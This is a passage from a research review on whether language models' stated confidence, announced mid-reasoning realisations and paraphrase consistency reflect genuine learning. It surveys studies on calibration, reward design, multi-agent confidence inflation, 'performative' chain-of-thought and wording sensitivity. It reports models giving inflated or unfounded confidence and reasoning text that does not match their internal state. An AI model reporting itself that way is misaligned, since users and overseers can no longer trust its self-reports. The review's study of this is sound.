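AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The example's value is 0.82, and it would be the same if the model had accurately stated 10%, 40% and 80%, because only the order of the confidence levels matters. By contrast, a model that states 30% every time and is right 30% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

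Ranking answers by confidence is very useful in practice. Ou and colleagues restarted an agent whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, up to a limit of ten attempts. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. Always running ten attempts and taking the most common answer reached only 47.5%.

*BrowseConf* measured confidence only at the end of a search, but a report of learning depends on the difference between confidence before the search and after it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' confidence is useful for ranking but unusable as a probability without recalibration, which means replacing each stated figure with the accuracy that went with it in the past. Recalibration works as long as conditions stay the same. If a search inflates confidence, 60%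 before it and 95% after it are on different scales, and the difference between them has no clear meaning. A user would need one correction table for answers from memory and another for answers after a search.

Even with both tables, good ranking among final answers wouldn't show that confidence rises most on the questions where the search helped most. A design like Kale's could test this directly, since each model answers the same question with and without search. The researcher would compare the rise in confidence on questions where the answer went from wrong to right with the rise on questions where it stayed wrong.

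### Current frontier models

Newer models don't reliably rank their answers either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how frontier models misjudge an author's age, tested whether each model's confidence predicted whether it was right. In five of the six models, confidence either didn't predict correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and reliably between models, so a stated figure was better evidence of which model the user had asked than of whether the answer was right. The study covered one unusual task without any search, so it doesn't overturn the *BrowseConf* result, but it shows that good ranking can't be taken for granted.

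Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found similar differences between models on a quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, and it got 97.1% of the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 97.8%, but it got only 84.3% right. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its average stated confidence was 89.3%, so it was underconfident.

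Sánchez's main experiment was closer to a web search. Agents answered each of 41 financial questions three times, using a folder of invented documents that held either only the relevant ones or many irrelevant ones as well. Adding the irrelevant documents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's tool calls per question from 5.8 to 18.4 and lowered its accuracy from 82.9% to 78.9%. All six models did more work and were less accurate. With the irrelevant documents included, they correctly answered between 38% and 71% of the questions that needed five linked look-ups. Sánchez writes that the agents state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong, and concludes that users should ask for the document behind each claim and ignore the stated confidence. The exact figures are uncertain, because there were only 41 questions and he found that the automatic grader affected several conclusions. His advice still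 seems sound, because a user can check a document.

Better models may not solve this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning. Two models beat the human tester's Brier score. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better than older ones, and several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly.

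### Training on confidence

Ordinary training for search agents rewards right answers and ignores confidence, so nothing discourages a model from stating 99% every time. Xuan and colleagues added confidence to the reward. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence between 0 and 1. An existing method pays

R = y − λ(q − y)²

With λ = 1, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so the reward does little to encourage correct answers when confidence is low. On Natural Questions, this reward cut the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

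Their own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer, and R = −β₂q² for a wrong one

Here β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers that set how strongly confidence affects the reward. The reward is now at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer always scores higher. The reward still encourages higher confidence in right answers and lower confidence in wrong ones.

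This version worked better. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions not used in the models' training, the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%. Its AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763, which matters most because it shows that the model had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount would have left AUROC unchanged. Xuan and colleagues also found better calibration with a live web search service and with code execution, although calibration on hard competition maths stayed poor.

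The repair was only partial. Even on the material used for training, ECE remained between 0.24 and 0.33 for all three models, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters. The result may not hold in a model hundreds of times larger. It is also unclear what the models learned to track. They may have picked up signs of a bad search in the retrieved text, such as passages that disagree with each other. A second model reading the same pages could use those signs too, so the improvement needn't come from privileged access.

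### Confidence during group discussion

Confidence also rises when models consult each other. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of three to seven open-weight models discuss questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields. In the first round, each model answered alone and stated its confidence. In up to four later rounds, each model saw the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and could revise its own.

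Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 5.54 points, to 93.10, in runs that ended with the right answer, and by 10.49 points, to 89.34, in runs that ended with a wrong one. The gap between right and wrong runs therefore shrank from almost 9 points before any discussion (about 88 versus 79) to less than 4 afterwards. Part of the difference in gains may be a ceiling effect, since the wrong runs started lower and had more room to rise, but whatever the cause, the final confidence scores were less useful than the initial ones for telling right runs from wrong ones.

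The groups did learn something on balance. Across six of the eight datasets, the initial majority was right in about 39% of runs and the final answer in about 56%. As in the invented search example, the reports are right on average about the direction of change, but they are much less useful for judging whether a particular group improved its answer or became convinced of a wrong one. The rise in confidence after a model changes its answer is a slightly better sign. It was 10.56 points in runs that ended right and 7.42 in runs that ended wrong.

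On two sets of questions that require combining facts, letting the models retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the number of models from three to seven made no significant difference. A search can therefore improve answers a lot, even though the confidence that comes with it is a poor measure of the improvement.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, describes a related failure in competitive debates. Models' stated confidence rose as the debate went on, and opposing sides gave confidence levels that could not both be right.

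### Predicting what one will remember

In psychology, a judgment of learning is a person's estimate, made after studying something, of how likely they are to remember it on a later test. Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, compared people's judgments with those of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. They posted a first version, *Judgment of Learning*, in October 2024, and all three models are now old.

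The study used 45 sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each came after another sentence that either fitted it (Bill has chronic alcoholism) or didn't (Bill likes to play golf). The 78 people in the final sample each read 22 pairs and rated how memorable the second sentence was, from 1 to 10. They then saw 44 sentences, half of them new, and said which they recognised. The models rated memorability on the same scale, 100 times for each pair in each context. People's ratings predicted which sentences they would recognise, and no model's ratings did so comparably well.

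Huff and Ulakci compared the GPT models' ratings with what the human participants remembered. The models never took a memory test, so the study did not test whether they can predict their own future memory, although Liu and colleagues' survey describes it that way. The participants also had an advantage because they were predicting their own memory rather than someone else's. The study shows that these models were poor judges of what humans find memorable, but it leaves open whether a model can judge its own learning.

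A version for models would need a way to make them forget part of what they read. A researcher could have a model read a long document and predict how well it will answer questions about each passage, then fill the context with other material before asking the questions. To test for privileged access, the researcher would have a second model read the same passages and predict how well the first model will do.

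## Announced realisations in the middle of reasoning

The models in the search experiments stated their confidence because they were prompted to. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, also report learning unprompted. Halfway through a maths problem, one may write that it has spotted a mistake and start again. This is a small report of learning, since it implies that the model now understands something it missed a few lines earlier. The weights don't change during this process, so any change must be in the activations or the text.

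### DeepSeek's aha moment

The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to the model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The training rewarded right answers in the right format and did not score the model's reasoning. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew much longer.

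A partly trained version received this question: if a > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x? It squared twice and reached

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

Some lines later the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and squared both sides again, and the printed excerpt stops there. One new idea that would help is to treat the equation as a quadratic in a. It then factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and the only valid solution is x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The excerpt shows no such idea after the announced realisation, only the model repeating a step it had already taken.

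*DeepSeek-R1* also uses "aha moment" for an event in the training run, a sudden rise in how often the model wrote "wait" while reflecting. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains the phrase as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model before reinforcement learning, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" when it answered 500 maths questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so more often, but this did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. The model clearly learned a great deal of mathematics during training, but it doesn't follow that it learns something each time it writes "aha".

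### A million traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (January 2026), d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested this on more than a million chains of thought, or traces. They fine-tuned three small models, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, with the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had used, and evaluated a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) every 50 training steps. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, worked on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles in which a car has to get out of a crowded grid. For maths alone it produced 320,000 traces, making eight attempts at each of 500 problems at each of 20 checkpoints and four temperatures.

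Their definition of an aha moment has three conditions. Let P_i(correct) be the share of attempts at a problem that checkpoint i gets right, and let S = 1 mean that a trace contains a shift, a change of approach partway through. An aha moment occurs for that problem at checkpoint k if

1. P_i(correct) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint i,
2. P_i(S = 1) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint i,
3. P_k(correct | S = 1) − P_k(correct) > δ₃.

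The model used to fail the problem and rarely changed approach on it, but now the attempts in which it changes approach do better than its attempts overall. The thresholds δ are usually 0.125, or one attempt in eight.

To find shifts, the researchers searched each trace for phrases such as "wait" or "scratch that", then had GPT-4o judge whether the plan really changed. They counted doubtful cases as no shift. The judgement is hard even for people. On a check of 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time, but two humans agreed with each other only 70% of the time. The method would also miss any change of approach that the model didn't announce.

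Even by this definition, some of the printed aha moments look unimpressive. In one, the model calculated an angle of −40°, remarked that an angle should be positive, and answered 40, which counted because it was correct. In a better example, the model had to minimise 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. It dropped an approach that gave infinity, switched to a standard inequality and found the right answer, 64.

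A third case comes from the crossword clue "Shoe liner at home on fish". The task prompt included this clue as a worked example, with a failed first attempt, a decision to re-evaluate and the answer, INSOLE. The model's "realisation" repeats the example almost word for word. Lindsey's worry about a playbook for introspective language is usually hard to confirm because nobody can search all the training data, but in this case the wording the model repeated was in the prompt.

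### Why the pooled figures mislead

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one, but most of this gap comes from combining results from different tasks.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sliding blocks | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
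| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, maths | 5.0% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never solved a sliding-block puzzle, with or without a shift in approach. But it shifted often on these puzzles, so they make up about 83% of its traces with a shift and only 41% of those without. They therefore lower the average accuracy of traces with a shift far more. On maths alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, which is still a large gap. On crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate.

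Differences in difficulty between maths problems may also contribute to the maths gap, since harder problems may prompt more changes of approach. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, the advantage for traces with a shift was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Even an 8-point difference doesn't necessarily mean that shifts do harm. The model has a reason to change course when an attempt starts badly. Similarly, people who take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't, because headaches are a reason to take painkillers. To measure the effect of a shift, we would need to know how the same attempt would have ended without one.

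The set-up may also have penalised starting over, because the maths prompt imposed a limit of 750 tokens (word pieces) and a model that restarted might run out of room. DeepSeek-R1 normally solves well over 90% of this set of problems, so its 54% here suggests that something was limiting its performance. Its shift rate is also uncertain, at 0.25% or less in the paper's main text but around 5% in the detailed results.

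The study does show that a model's announced change of approach is not a sign of a better answer. These shifts did not become more useful as training went on, which casts some doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning had taught the models to have insights.

### A second look on request

The same study also tested more directly whether reconsidering helps. After a model answered, the researchers ran it again with an added sentence telling it to wait, reconsider and think the problem through step by step. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Reconsidering changed 50,574 wrong answers to right ones and 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. On crosswords, the model's accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

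So the small model could solve more problems than it did at first, but its spontaneous changes of approach didn't produce those gains. The same treatment raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.97 points and lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.19. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tried three wordings of the request, all of which asked the model to reconsider. They don't describe a run with a neutral sentence, which would show how much of the gain comes from a second attempt with a fresh token budget.

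They also asked whether the second look helps most when the model is uncertain. Their measure was entropy, calculated at each position t from the probabilities p_t(v) that the model gives to each possible next token v:

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probabilities spread out. Averaging it over the response gives one figure per trace. In the most uncertain fifth of maths traces, the second pass raised accuracy by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 in the rest. That may partly be because those traces started at 19.7% accuracy and had more room to improve. When the researchers adjusted for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy no longer predicted success on the second pass in the full set of maths traces. It did predict success in a smaller test on the final checkpoint.

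### Three ways to read an answer early

Unlike the work above, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the models. It studies two much larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions, and uses three methods to test whether the final answer is already predictable at each point in the chain of thought.

An attention probe reads the answer from the activations. The simple probe described earlier looks at one position in the text, but a model may encode its current answer at some positions and not at others. An attention probe therefore learns which positions to read. In its basic form, with h_i as the activations at position i, it computes

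a_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j), then p = softmax(W Σ_i a_i h_i + b)

The weights a_i add up to 1 and determine how much each position counts. The softmax function turns the result into a probability for each of the options A to D. Training determines the values of q, W and b. The training label is the answer the model eventually gives, whether or not that answer is right. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on traces cut off at random points, so that it would work at any stage of the reasoning.

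On easy questions, the attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions. An ordinary linear probe was 31.9% accurate. With random labels as a control, the attention probe was 28.2% accurate, which is about chance.

Forced answering needs no training. The researchers cut the chain of thought at some point, add text that ends the reasoning and begins the answer, and read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. This shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there.

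The text monitor is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sees only the words written so far. It was told to infer where the reasoning was heading without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour an option. If the probe and the forced answer succeed while the monitor fails, the reasoning model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

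On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over a trace and took the difference. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks differed much less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

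One of the easy questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's reading didn't change. A reader of this text would have thought the model was working towards an answer.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. The word may be too strong, because someone who is 90% sure of an answer can still have good reason to check the alternatives. But the checking usually changed little: on the easy questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. The probe's early reading also doesn't show that the model has private knowledge, because a strong outside model that was free to solve these easy questions could often have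 guessed DeepSeek-R1's answer without seeing any reasoning.

A different method reaches a similar conclusion about individual steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought and measured how much this altered the probability of the model's final answer y*. If s is the original step, s′ the altered one and c the preceding text, the effect is

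E(c) = P(y* | c, s) − P(y* | c, s′)

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of altering each step once with the preceding steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because an intact context can make up for a damaged step. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. In Kimi-K2.6, a model with around a trillion parameters, over 30% of the steps on maths problems scored 0.005 or less, so altering them moved the probability by about half a percentage point at most. They call these steps decorative. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B.

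Some of the decorative steps were self-checks, the kind of text in which realisations tend to appear. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct self-check in place. The model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, the model followed its check and recovered. Self-checks that the model uses and ones it ignores can look the same on the page, so a reader can't tell them apart.

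A step might also score low because another step does the same job, but such redundancy can't explain much of the result. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps all at once preserved most of the accuracy, while accuracy quickly collapsed when they deleted high-scoring steps.

Apart from the cases above, where the reasoning adds nothing to an answer, reasoning can fail by leaving out what determined the answer.

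### Turning points in confident and unconfident traces

If much of the reasoning on easy questions is for show, the realisations in it might be too. Boppana and colleagues tested this by comparing two groups of DeepSeek-R1's traces on the easy questions. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces work much like the sessions about buttons in the soil chemistry example, because the model's answer never changed and there was nothing to realise about it.

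Gemini labelled the turning points in each trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates per step were:

| Turning point | Steadily confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Turning points were a little over twice as common when the model was less sure. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with totals of 0.053 when it was more sure and 0.096 when it was less sure, and its realisations alone differed by a factor of six. This is evidence that the announcements are connected to something inside the model.

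The abstract goes further and says that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. A twofold difference in rates is too small to support that. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that the steadily confident traces contained roughly 28% of the steps and 15% of the turning points. The other traces needn't contain large shifts either, since a trace in which the probe stays at 85% throughout would be among them.

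DeepSeek-R1's realisations have a ratio of 2.25, compared with 4.5 for the good result in the soil chemistry example, where there were 90 reports of learning after informative documents and 20 after sham ones. Seeing a realisation should make a reader somewhat more inclined to think the answer was in doubt.

A stricter test is whether the realisation and the internal change happen at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's leading answer and checked whether a turning point came within ten steps before or after. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as otherwise on the easy questions, but not on the hard ones. GPT-OSS gave conflicting results on the two sets, and changing the window or the size of the jump changed the pattern. They conclude that no simple rule links the two in time. A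 grounded report should come after the internal change that causes it. The data also fit a looser link, in which a difficult question produces both an unstable answer and a lot of hesitant prose.

In individual traces, an announced realisation can coincide with a change in the answer the model was about to give. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of `print tuple[0]` in Python 3, for a given tuple. In Python 2 the line prints the first item, but in Python 3 it is an error, because `print` needs parentheses. The probe at first predicted option B, the Python 2 answer, reaching 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 the model began to discuss the difference between the two versions. At about the same point, the probe's prediction moved away from B and the model corrected its written reasoning.

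### Uncertain, but not improved

The two studies seem to disagree about whether realisations are genuine because they measured different things. Boppana and colleagues tested whether a realisation goes with an unsettled answer, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested whether it goes with a correct one. Realisations can go with unsettled answers even if they don't go with correct ones.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces. In 600, its answer is settled from the start and is right 95% of the time. In the other 400, its answer is unsettled. Realisations occur in 10% of the settled traces and 20% of the unsettled ones, which is about the ratio for DeepSeek-R1. Suppose also that a realisation raises accuracy from 30% to 40% in unsettled traces and makes no difference in settled ones.

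There are then 140 traces with a realisation, of which 89 (64%) are right, and 860 without one, of which 609 (71%) are right. Traces with realisations are less accurate, even though no realisation did harm and some helped, because realisations occur in cases the model was already more likely to get wrong.

These invented numbers show only that the findings are compatible. In the small models, the shifts may really have been useless or harmful. The studies also counted different events. The instructions for labelling DeepSeek-R1's traces listed "Hmm" as a possible sign of reconsideration, whereas d'Aliberti and Ribeiro required an actual change of plan.

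In Qwen2.5-1.5B's maths traces, shifts were less common when entropy was high, which is still hard to reconcile with the idea that realisations mark uncertainty. On crosswords, they were more common when entropy was high. The most likely explanation is that entropy measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. A model's uncertainty about how to phrase the next sentence can be high while its uncertainty about the answer is low, or the reverse. The probe measures only uncertainty about the answer.

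### Better answers found and dropped

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making the missing comparison between a model's answer before a realisation and its answer afterwards. The study tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. People often solve these by suddenly seeing a clue in a new way. In the models' visible reasoning, the researchers tracked the current answer, the clues used to support it and whether the two fitted together. They scored each from 0 to 1 and averaged the three.

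They also separated talk of reconsidering from substantive revisions, in which something specific prompts the model to change its answer or its use of the evidence. Only 15% of the candidate moments qualified as substantive for Kimi K2.6, compared with 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reflective phrases alone are therefore a poor guide to how much a model is revising, and a worse guide for some models than for others.

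| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Better readings not adopted | Detected conflicts without effective revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 15.9% | 10.8% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 53.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 55.3% | 32.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 58.4% | 24.5% | 32.7% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 41.0% |

All eleven models were more accurate at the end of their reasoning than at the start, by between 0.6 and 11.4 points. These results favour revision more than the small models' maths results do, and they avoid the painkiller problem because they compare the first and last answers within each trace. But the gain includes the effect of every step between those answers, including ordinary ones. In Qwen 3.8 Max, almost every correction accompanied a successful realisation, but this is partly true by definition,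 because a right answer adds a third of the total score the researchers use to judge success.

The first two columns also leave out traces with no visible first or final answer. Doubao 2.1 Pro got 41.2% of all 400 puzzles right, so its 86.4% covers an easy subset. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged 105 characters per puzzle, compared with about 19,000 for Kimi K3, so the researchers had very little of Sol's thinking to judge.

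The last two columns show two failures that a count of right answers would miss. A model can find a better reading of the puzzle and then abandon it, as Doubao 2.1 Pro did with 653 of the 1,084 better readings it found. A model can also notice that its answer conflicts with a clue and carry on without fixing it. In every model, at least about a third of the traces with a detected conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. In these traces, the statement "this doesn't fit" may be true, but it doesn't change what the model does next.

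Guo and colleagues then tested whether a model's earlier reasoning makes it less likely to abandon a wrong answer. They took cases in which a model had noticed a conflict while favouring a wrong answer, and had it continue with either all its previous reasoning in the context or only the puzzle and a neutral note of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong answer in 56.7% of 60 cases with its earlier reasoning and 25.0% without it. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the figures were 47.7% and 9.1% of 44 cases.

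The models dropped wrong answers more easily than they found the right ones. Qwen 3.7 Plus repaired 18.3% of the cases when its earlier reasoning was removed and 10.0% when it was kept. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the rates were 15.9% and 11.4%. In cases where the model had been right from the start, removing the earlier reasoning led to more errors.

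## The same question in different words

An answer that holds up through a long chain of reasoning may still depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a model reads in one of the soil chemistry papers that lime raises the pH of soil. It should give the same answer to "What does lime do to soil pH?" and "A farmer spreads lime on a field. Does the pH go up or down?", because both questions depend on the same fact. If the model gets only one of them right, it has learned to respond to a particular sentence, and a report that it now understands liming would be an overstatement.

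In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) count a system as understanding a subject if its average score over a set of questions reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives an absurd answer. The set must include natural rephrasings of each question. Their definition deliberately ignores the system's internal state and tests only its behaviour.

### Counting the pairs that agree

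Paraphrase consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. A researcher asks n wordings, records the answers a₁ to aₙ, and counts the pairs that match. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all, so

C = (number of pairs with aᵢ = aⱼ) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question in five wordings, before and after it studies a document. Before, the answers are W, X, W, Y and Z. Only one of the ten possible pairs of answers matches, so C, the share of matching pairs, is 1/10. Afterwards, the answers are W, W, W, W and Z. The four Ws form six matching pairs, so C is 6/10.

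The model has become more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. If the right answer is B, it gave one correct answer before studying and gives none now. A model that replies "I don't know" every time also scores 10/10 for consistency. Anyone who reports C should therefore report accuracy as well.

The researcher also has to leave out any wording that the model saw while studying. Suppose the document nearly repeats the second wording, and the model learns only to answer that wording with A. Its answers become A, A, A, C, D, and C rises from 1/10 to 3/10. Without the second wording, the answers are A, A, C, D both before and after, and C stays at 1/6.

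### ParaRel

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this measure to BERT and similar models, which fill in blanks in sentences. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its first channel. A consistent model gives the same channel for "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". The researchers made the task easier by limiting the models to plausible answers. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that have only one right answer.

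The best model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs. It was right 48.1% of the time on a standard wording, but right on every wording for only 29.5% of facts. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

Training a model only for consistency can make it much less accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller BERT to give the same answer to differently worded questions about three relations, then tested it on other relations. When they combined this with ordinary language training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the ordinary training, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

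The models' last-layer activations at the blank grouped mainly by sentence pattern, and much less by the subject of the sentence. In nearly all the models, how strongly the activations grouped had almost no correlation with how consistent the answers were. So a researcher can't judge consistency from the overall similarity of activations, and has to ask the model the questions.

### Steady scores and changing answers

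Recent models are far more accurate than BERT, but their answers still depend on wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on trivia and mathematics. They graded each trivia answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted the questions whose answers received different grades when the wording changed. The table gives some of their results for SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

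| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy on original wording | SimpleQA: accuracy of majority answer | SimpleQA: questions with mixed grades | GSM8K: accuracy on original wording | GSM8K: accuracy of majority answer | GSM8K: questions with mixed grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 16.3% | 33.8% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2% | 3.5% | 35.5% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 16.5% |
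| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 62.7% | 60.3% | 47.6% |

Rewording the SimpleQA questions barely changed GPT-4.1's overall score, but it changed the grade on almost 30% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others. Answers on SimpleQA may be less consistent than this suggests, because two different wrong answers receive the same grade. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent overall, and so were models that reasoned in writing first.

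*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how stored memories about a user can distort a model's answers, also found steady failure rates in newer models when it reran 50 samples with new wording. GPT-5.2's rate on one test stayed at 52%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's on another went from 36% to 34%. This shows that the benchmark's totals don't depend on particular phrases, but it doesn't show that the same samples failed both times.

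*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences when it tested eight open models on an average of 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 93.4% of GSM8K problems right as originally worded. It got 99.2% right on at least one wording, but only 38.2% right on every wording. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between the share solved on at least one wording and the share solved on every wording averaged 74.7 percentage points.

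Most of that width comes from the number of wordings. A model that independently failed each wording 5% of the time would answer the original and all 20 rewordings correctly on only 34% of problems. This is a rough comparison, because real failures cluster on hard problems, but it shows how a fairly reliable model can get a low worst-case score. Any two of the hypothetical model's answers to the same problem would still be both right or both wrong 90.5% of the time, however many wordings were tested.

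Scoring a model on its best wording of each question can instead overstate what it knows. Thakur and colleagues interpret a right answer to any rewording as a hidden capability. On MMLU, a set of four-option questions, Mistral-7B rose from 54.8% on the original wording to 92.4% on the best wording of each question. But someone guessing at random on each of 20 wordings would get at least one right 99.7% of the time.

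They also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. But a model that starts at 94.8% has very little to gain, so a fairer comparison is the share of a model's right answers that stay right under every rewording. On GSM8K, that share was 40% for GPT-OSS-20B, the most accurate model, and 6% for Mistral-7B. This fits Faghih and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are more consistent.

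### Consistency after new information

Testing a report of learning requires comparing the model's consistency before and after it learns something. Elazar and colleagues came close to this by comparing versions of the model RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. As the training text increased from 10 million to 100 million to 1 billion tokens, accuracy rose from 17.3% to 22.1% to 38.0%, and consistency rose from 29.8% to 31.5% to 50.6%. So accuracy and consistency can rise together as a model learns. However, a smaller version trained on only 1 million tokens was 11.2% accurate and 37.1% consistent, so a model with very little knowledge can still be more consistent than models with more.

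When a model looks things up, rewording the question can also change which passages it retrieves. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured this with Llama-3.1-8B and a search component that fetched five passages for each question. On TriviaQA, the passages fetched for two wordings overlapped by 32.5%, and a judging model found 77.8% agreement between the answers. When every wording came with the same passages, agreement rose to 88.5%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, agreement rose from 48.2% to 69.7%.

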